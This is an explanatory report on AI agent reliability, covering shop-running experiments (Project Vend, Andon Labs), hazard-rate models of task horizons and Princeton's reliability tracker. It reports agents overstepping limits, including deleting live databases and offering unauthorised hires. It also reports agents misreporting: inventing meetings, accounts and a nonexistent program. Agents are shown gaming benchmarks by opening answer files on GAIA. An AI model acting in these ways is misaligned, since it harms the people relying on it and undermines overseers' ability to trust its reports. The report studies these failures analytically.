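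Others blame the users. Alvim thinks Crane should be ashamed of trying to shift responsibility for his own decisions onto a program. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget, more calmly, that companies should apply the controls that professional developers already know. That would mean keeping live passwords away from agents, holding independent backups and practising how to restore them. This is sound advice for a company with engineers, but less useful to the people Replit is meant for, who use an agent because they aren't developers and may never have heard of a separate test database. Even Crane, who runs a software company, didn't know what his token could do, and Railway accepts some responsibility for that.

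Crane mostly blames product design. The fixes he lists are narrower tokens, approvals that an agent can't give itself, and backups stored away from the original. Replit and Railway also focused on design, and their main repairs changed what an agent can reach or how quickly a deletion becomes final. A major advantage of these repairs is that they don't depend on the agent understanding or obeying anything.

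They also limit what agents can be used for. An agent with no access to live data can't delete it, but it also can't correct a customer's booking or repair a fault in the running system. Companies that want agents to do such work will have to give them some access, and then the model's error rate matters again. Abdelwahab proposes making as many actions as possible reversible. That works for a deleted volume, but not for a payment that has reached the wrong person or an email that a customer has already read.

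## A shop run by a language model: errors over long tasks

The coding agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage within moments, but an agent working for weeks can also fail through many small mistakes. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes what went wrong.

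### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack, a chat program. It could search the web, but its emails reached only Andon Labs, which restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly posed as the wholesalers.

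A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The shop's full history would not fit, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on information such as the current balance.

Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, adopted an employee's suggestion to sell to order, and refused requests for dangerous goods. But it was bad at making money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send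 payments to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee questioned whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems, and suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

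### The blue blazer

On 31 March Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

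On 1 April, Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, security had explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to the staff and went back to normal.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The date seems to have helped it recover, but the explanation it gave was also made up. The episode resembles Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which false totals in the record led models to make further errors. An agent that treats its own earlier statements as facts can build on a mistake for hours. Anthropic also notes that parts of the setup were misleading. For example, Claudius's instructions told it to expect email, but it was talking to people on Slack.

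### Better tools and a manager

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5, and had better tools. The inventory system showed what each item had cost, a customer database tracked orders, and payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

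According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up a new product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery estimates, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was less help. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these lost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount lost only part of it. Cash turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it put the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until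 morning.

Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but as many as one in ten if they tend to miss the same errors.

Some failures remained. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

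The second phase shows that an agent can run such a shop much better, but not which change caused the improvement. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management over the same few months, with no unchanged shop for comparison. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

### Other shops

Other models struggled too. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and had tried six models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at more than $14,000 and says none made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. An agent running on GPT-5 described a program it did not have for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when challenged, it gave a name and a list of settings for the program.

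In the most expensive case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 credits for $1 each. One customer bought 1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credits. The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent reported about $493,000 in costs and $40 in revenue, and eventually cancelled the orders. As with the impossible requests in Wu and colleagues' test, the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until someone asked. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often put them back on track.

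Many of these customers were trying to trick the agents, which is not a test of reliability in ordinary use. People also tried to trick the agent in the best-known trial, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in late 2025. According to the reporter Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius kept to its rules while a handful of people used it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, it cut all its prices to zero and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge, gave everything away after a reporter showed it forged board papers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals because the conversations had filled its context window. If so, a busy shop with honest customers could have the same problem.

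In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna got $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees, and the rent was $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but found an employee who could come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The shop was still losing money in September, according to an SFGate article summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The loss alone is weak evidence about Luna's management, because a new boutique that pays $90,000 a year in rent could easily lose money under a human manager too.

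### A constant risk of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of how quickly the chance of failure grows with the length of a task, which stories about shops can't show. The model assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through two days of the same length, because the risk compounds over minutes in the same way that errors compound over steps.

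Let λ (lambda) be the risk per minute, which survival analysts call the hazard rate. The chance of getting through t minutes without failing is e^(−λt). The time horizon at success rate p is the length at which this chance equals p:

T(p) = −ln(p)/λ

Dividing by the 50% horizon removes λ:

T(p)/T(50%) = ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The ratio is −0.223/−0.693, or 0.322, for 80% and −0.01005/−0.693, or 0.0145, for 99%. The table applies these ratios to the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

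| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 0.322 | 93 min |
| 90% | 0.152 | 44 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 25 s |

Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter. The 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after about six doublings. Ord estimated that this would take about four years at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would shorten the wait to about a year and a half.

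Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first shopkeeper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If its risk of failure were constant, it would complete eight hours of human work without failing only about 0.4% of the time (0.5^(480/59)). Yet Claudius kept its shop open for a month. Ord's model describes tasks that a single failure ruins, whereas a shopkeeper who misprices a cube loses some money and can still make the next sale. The model is therefore of little use for estimating how long an agent can keep a business going, and more useful for estimating how long it can go without a mistake.

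### Ninety-three minutes or 27

The constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 27. The prediction is much closer for Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 19 minutes against a measured 15.

The 27 minutes are not a separate measurement. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results and reads both horizons off it. The curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

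where h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success declines. If a model solves a few very long tasks but fails some medium ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter. A flatter curve moves the two horizons apart, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* suspects that something like this happened with Opus 4.5, and that luck or overfitting on tasks of eight hours or more raised its score. Overfitting means learning the particular test instead of the skill.

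Both figures are also uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the model's 50% horizon to 320 minutes, and a correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The 80% horizon is even less certain. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length alone changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. A threefold gap for one model is therefore weak evidence against a constant risk. The evidence is stronger because earlier models' 80% horizons were also shorter than a constant risk implies, though by less.

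### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

An agent may be most likely to fail early, for instance because it has misunderstood the task. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s is a time scale, and κ (kappa) determines how the risk changes over time. At κ = 1 the risk is constant, as in Ord's model. Above 1 it rises, as with a car part that wears out, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The value for humans was about 0.37, which could mean that people who get through the first few minutes seldom fail later. Newer models had a lower risk throughout, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

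Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant risk of failure after all. A falling risk makes long tasks more feasible than his first model suggested, but short ones less dependable. It also explains part of the gap for Opus 4.5. With κ at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human value. Ord had expected such a value for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models.

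The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". For Opus 4.5, METR's curve would imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while a constant risk would imply four minutes, and neither estimate is reliable enough to plan around.

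The risk may not fall at all. Zhao proves that if a curve of success against task length has a β or κ of 1 or less, it can't rule out a rising risk, however precise the data. A mix of easy and hard tasks can widen the gap between horizons, and it can also make a constant or rising risk look like a falling one.

Running the same task twice can help separate these explanations. Suppose an agent attempts a one-hour task twice. If its risk of failure stays constant during a task, it is as likely to succeed both times as to complete a single two-hour task. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a new one, so the agent is less likely to succeed both times than to complete the two-hour task. If the risk rises, it is more likely to succeed both times.

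In METR's older data, two successes corresponded to less than twice the task length for all five frontier models, which suggests that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, contrary to Hamilton's reading. In the newer data, whether it rises depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also has to assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm. If human time is only a loose guide to difficulty, that could produce the same result. Settling the question requires experiments that lengthen one task step by step, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

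### The longest horizons

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can no longer show how far ahead the best models are.

The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for anybody who wants to hand over a job and not redo it. If a model had a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours and a constant risk of failure, its 80% horizon would be about five hours. At the ratio METR found for Opus 4.5, it would be only an hour and a half. The 99% horizon would be at most 14 minutes, because a risk that fell during the task would make it shorter.

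Even these figures apply only to tasks like METR's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that these tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and have few resource limits. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has customers who want discounts and a budget that can run out.

### The same mistake or a different one

Time horizons measure how often an agent fails but not whether it fails the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts. Bias is the tendency to make one particular mistake, and variance is the tendency to give different results on different tries:

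error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right price for a cube is $10. An agent that always quotes $7 has a bias of −3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. An agent that quotes $7 half the time and $13 the other half has no bias, but its variance is 9, so its error is the same. An agent that alternates between $6 and $10 averages $8, which gives a squared bias of 4, a variance of 4 and an error of 8. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0% for the first agent, 100% for the second and 50% for the third.

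The study uses this measure to examine how very capable systems will fail. It compares failures from bias to consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and failures from variance to industrial accidents. Its title comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing any single goal. In an artificial environment the researchers built to check their findings, variance came to account for most of the error as models got larger.

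A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If a new version cuts the squared bias from 9 to 1 and the variance from 3 to 2, total error falls from 12 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67%. Finding out whether larger models are less reliable therefore requires looking at the variance itself as well as its share.

Bias is also weak evidence of an unwanted goal. In Wunderlich's test, 33 models told the user to walk to the car wash every time. That error is pure bias, but it doesn't suggest that the models had a goal of keeping the car dirty. Claudius's discounts look like bias too, since it resumed them after saying it would stop, and a habit of pleasing customers is enough to explain them.

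Consistent errors and errors that vary between attempts call for different remedies. Changing the rules can fix a consistent error, for example by having Claudius look up costs before it quotes a price. If errors vary, asking several times and taking the average or the most common answer can remove many of them, but this doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. The blue blazer episode may have been due to variance, since it happened once and then stopped. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same month many times under the same conditions, and it had only one run.

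## The same task run many times: measuring agent reliability

Nobody has rerun Claudius's month in the shop, but shorter tasks are easy to repeat. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University gave 15 models the same tasks several times. They also reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, and asked the models how sure they were of their results. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers presented the study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and publish the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

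Models in the tracker complete between 17% and 80% of their tasks, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. How well that conclusion holds depends on what the reliability score includes.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system does its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. A pump maker can estimate this because it knows what counts as a failure, how hard the pump will work and how hot the room will get. Nobody has settled these points for agents. If an agent books the right flight but breaks a company rule, people may disagree about whether it failed, and no one can list in advance every request or web page it will encounter. Rabanser and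 colleagues therefore measure four kinds of behaviour that recur in the standards of safety-critical industries. They present this as a working approach, not a new definition of reliability.

Consistency means doing the same thing each time under the same conditions. The American aviation regulator requires it of flight-critical software, and the nuclear regulator sets response times for the computers that protect reactors. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions get worse, which is why aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

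Predictability means that a system's confidence is a good guide to when it will fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures, and some systems switch to a limited safe mode when uncertainty gets too high. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that failures do little damage. Aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### The two benchmarks

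The study uses 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The easiest take one or two steps, and the hardest take six or more. Each has a single short answer, and people typically get more than 90% right.

The other benchmark is the airline part of τ-bench. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database while following the airline's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the expected state. The study uses 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the rules forbid cancelling.

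The plan was to run every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever a model allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In separate runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault such as a timeout, or tools returned data with renamed fields and different date formats. After finishing, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

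While preparing the final version, the Princeton researchers discovered that agents taking GAIA could open a file containing the right answer, could tell from file names which benchmark they were taking, and sometimes went straight to a website that hosts the answers. The researchers have fixed all three problems, along with a fault in their own software that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file.

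### Consistency

For each task, the researchers record the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

They then average this over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on outcome consistency. Four successes (p = 0.8) give 0.36, and three (p = 0.6) give only 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure needs to be read together with accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, solved 13% of the GAIA questions and scored 0.84 on outcome consistency, as high as any other model's score. GPT-5.5 solved 63% and scored 0.60. These figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

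The first draft of the study made a mistake in this calculation by giving a task zero unless all its runs ended the same way, so four successes out of five counted as no consistency. Four outside readers independently reported the mistake. The draft's scores ranged from about 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, which are averaged over both benchmarks and cover a partly different set of models, range from 55% to 87%. The agents are therefore more consistent than the draft suggested, though the Princeton researchers report that the general trend is the same.

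Even the corrected formula overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent whose success on every task is a coin toss should score 0, but it will average 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because some tosses agree by chance.

At least some of the τ-bench results seem to come from three runs of each task rather than five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5%, which is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. The figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also fit three runs and not five.

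On that basis, the outcome scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. This is a small improvement over two years, and with so few tasks it could easily be due to chance.

The study also measures whether an agent takes the same path each time. Suppose an agent looks up a customer, searches for flights and books one. On the next run, it searches before looking up the customer. Comparing how often each kind of action occurs gives a score of 1, because both runs contain the same three actions. Comparing their order gives a score of one third, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes.

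All 15 agents are more consistent from run to run in the kinds of action they take (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they take them (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign that agents plan poorly. But the gap is partly a result of how the scores are defined, since changing the order of actions lowers only the order score. A varying order may not matter to a customer who gets the right booking, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

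An agent's costs also vary from run to run. The score for resource use is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its average. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is 0.61. Agents scored between 0.68 and 0.81, and they scored lower on GAIA than on τ-bench.

Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same company. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Claude 3 Haiku's results suggest that a weaker model may also be more consistent because there are more tasks it fails on every run.

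### Robustness

Robustness is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data changed format, but the test of tool failures was mild. In the study's outline of the code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. With faults on 20% of calls, an agent would see an error on only about 2% of all calls. The researchers say that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in real use.

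Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, nine of the 15 agents lost more than 15% of their accuracy, and the worst affected lost a third. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agents have. An airline agent can do only a few things with a booking, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. A research agent that misreads a question may search for something else and base the rest of its work on what it finds.

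They find it surprising that agents tolerate broken tools better than casual wording, but this could be because the agents rarely encountered a broken tool.

### Predictability

To measure calibration, the researchers group runs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average gap. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give about 0.5.

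A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Only this third measure counts towards the overall reliability score.

Calibration has improved a lot. On GAIA it rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and the best score was 0.97. Claude Opus 4.7's confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy. Discrimination is uneven. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73 on GAIA and GPT-5.5 scored 0.76, but the most accurate agent, which answered 79% of the questions correctly, scored only 0.57, so its confidence would be of very little help to users deciding which answers to check.

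Rabanser and colleagues report that, for most models on τ-bench, accepting only the results an agent was most confident about was no better than accepting results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. GPT-5.5 has a discrimination score of 0.72, but that score is based on only 16 failed runs.

Part of the improvement in predictability comes from higher accuracy alone. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would have a predictability score of 0.19 + 0.80 × accuracy. Its score would rise whenever it got more tasks right, even if it were no better at judging which ones it had got right. The table compares three models' scores with those of this hypothetical agent at the same accuracy.

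| | τ-bench, measured | τ-bench, always 90% | GAIA, measured | GAIA, always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

On τ-bench the models barely beat the imaginary agent, so nearly all of their apparent improvement in calibration could come from higher accuracy. They clearly beat it on GAIA, so they didn't just report high confidence throughout. The improvement on GAIA is therefore better evidence that models have become more realistic about their own work.

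An outside review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of draft papers, criticises the study's reliance on self-reported confidence, because the wording of the question can change the answer. The researchers had already argued that people who use commercial models have no other method, since the companies don't reveal the models' internal probabilities. That is a good reason to test self-reports, but low scores may reflect how the agents were asked as well as what they could have known.

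### Severity of failures

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (their average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst counts.

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. This is the clearest improvement in the study. The remaining violations are hardly milder, with an average severity of 0.60 for GPT-5.5 compared with 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common violations involve mistakes with money, such as refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5's average severity is based on only five runs, so it is weak evidence of how bad the model's rare failures can be.

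The judge, GPT-4o, is a further weakness. It is older than most of the agents whose transcripts it read, and its reliability as a judge of harm is uncertain, as the review on PREreview points out. It could also miss a subtle overpayment that the agent missed.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster on the hundredth would still have a high average. They want companies to treat safety as a separate requirement. They also argue that tests like theirs would have exposed the weakness of Replit's agent before it deleted a live database. One such test would reword the ban on deletion and check whether the agent still obeyed it. Their claim is plausible, but they didn't test that agent.

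### The overall score

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The table shows how it changed between the oldest model and two recent ones.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench accuracy** | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
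| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| **GAIA accuracy** | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even for its time, so the comparison reflects a difference in size as well as two years of progress. If anything, this exaggerates the progress.

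The overall score depends heavily on how its components are weighted. Outcome consistency, which most people would call reliability, makes up only a ninth of the score, while predictability makes up a third. Without predictability, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 would both score about 0.78 on GAIA, so the whole gain on that benchmark comes from predictability, the component that depends most on accuracy.

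Princeton states that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, but the table shows a rise from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 to 0.79 for GPT-5.5. Princeton may be comparing GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on, which the study tested separately. Most of the rise in the table comes from robustness to broken tools, where GPT-5.2 did unusually badly.

No single set of weights suits everyone. The review on PREreview notes that a financial company would care far more about rule-breaking than about varying costs, and that equal weights give it no guidance. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users should choose their own weights. A brainstorming program that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use.

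Each benchmark also used only one agent design, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. That software also handles retries, fallback plans and requests for human approval, which are the main ways companies can make an agent dependable. The scores describe models running in two particular designs, and a better design could raise them.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

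The tracker offers some support for the view that better models become reliable anyway, which would make separate research on reliability unnecessary. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But ten more percentage points of accuracy goes with only about 0.03 more reliability. The correlation is also much stronger for predictability (0.93) than for consistency (0.54) or robustness (0.31). An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score higher on predictability as its accuracy rose, without getting any better at spotting its failures.

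If an agent's accuracy is a, the consistency formula implies that its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%, but only 0.04 at 60%. At 13% it is 0.55, because an agent that fails nearly everything has little room to vary. Agents that improve from 13% to 60% therefore pass through the range where the formula allows the most inconsistency, and further gains raise the minimum again.

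The measured scores follow this pattern. Outcome consistency is 0.80 for the agent that completes 17% of its tasks, between 0.55 and 0.73 for the five that complete 44% to 53%, and between 0.81 and 0.87 for the four that complete 75% to 80%. Consistency may have stayed flat over the past two years partly because agents' completion rates were moving through the middle of the range. If so, consistency on these two benchmarks should now start to rise faster.

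Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. But today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is nearly perfect, two agents with the same score can differ in how predictable their failures are.

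The tracker supports this for agents with middling accuracy. Three that complete between 50% and 53% of their tasks have overall scores of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73. One of them loses 4% of its accuracy when the instructions are reworded, and another loses 24%. Among three agents with accuracies of 79% to 80%, however, the overall scores range only from 0.84 to 0.86. Differences in reliability seem to shrink as accuracy rises, which fits the objection, though three agents are too few to be sure. Even these three break rules at different rates, from about 1% of runs to 6%.

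The argument about harder benchmarks depends on how people use agents. If an airline uses an agent to process the same kind of refund every year, better models may eventually make the agent as consistent as the job requires. But a company that gives its agents harder work whenever they improve will stay in the range where results vary most.

There is also disagreement about how much accuracy would be enough. In their post for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues write that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 bookings a day would still get about ten wrong. They concede that agents would reach full reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight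 line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Tests from outside Princeton have had mixed results. Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, ran 18 models repeatedly on routine office tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on all five tries (pass^5) for 52% of the tasks. Pass^5 treats a task the model always fails the same as one it fails only sometimes, so it can't separate inconsistency from a lack of ability.

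Toloka's later comparison, *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, found that 11 of 12 upgrades from a model to its successor improved results on repeated tasks, but the move to GPT-5.6 made them worse. In two-thirds of the cases that got worse, GPT-5.6 had written a wrong value or taken an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate ticket after completing the job correctly. Toloka can't rule out that OpenAI changed how it ran the models between the two rounds of tests. If the result holds, upgrades usually make agents more dependable, but companies still need to rerun their own tests after each one.

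## How much research and money go to reliability

Reliability almost certainly gets less published research than capability, but nobody has measured its share well. Estimates range from about 1% to about 30% of papers on language models and similar systems, depending on what counts as reliability. Spending figures are even scarcer because the companies that build the leading models don't publish how they divide their budgets.

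### Papers at the main conferences

AI researchers present much of their work at yearly conferences, which accept papers after other researchers review them. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that three of the largest conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and placed the paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

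The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). Most of the increase came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

These figures cover safety research, and reliability papers are counted separately. "Safety" here mostly means work on the most advanced models and the danger that they pursue unwanted aims. Its largest topics are interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), with 657 papers, and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend), with 457. A paper on how to stop models inventing court decisions, for example, would normally be classed under truthfulness and reliability. The published summary gives yearly figures only for safety, so it doesn't show whether reliability research grew or shrank over the same years.

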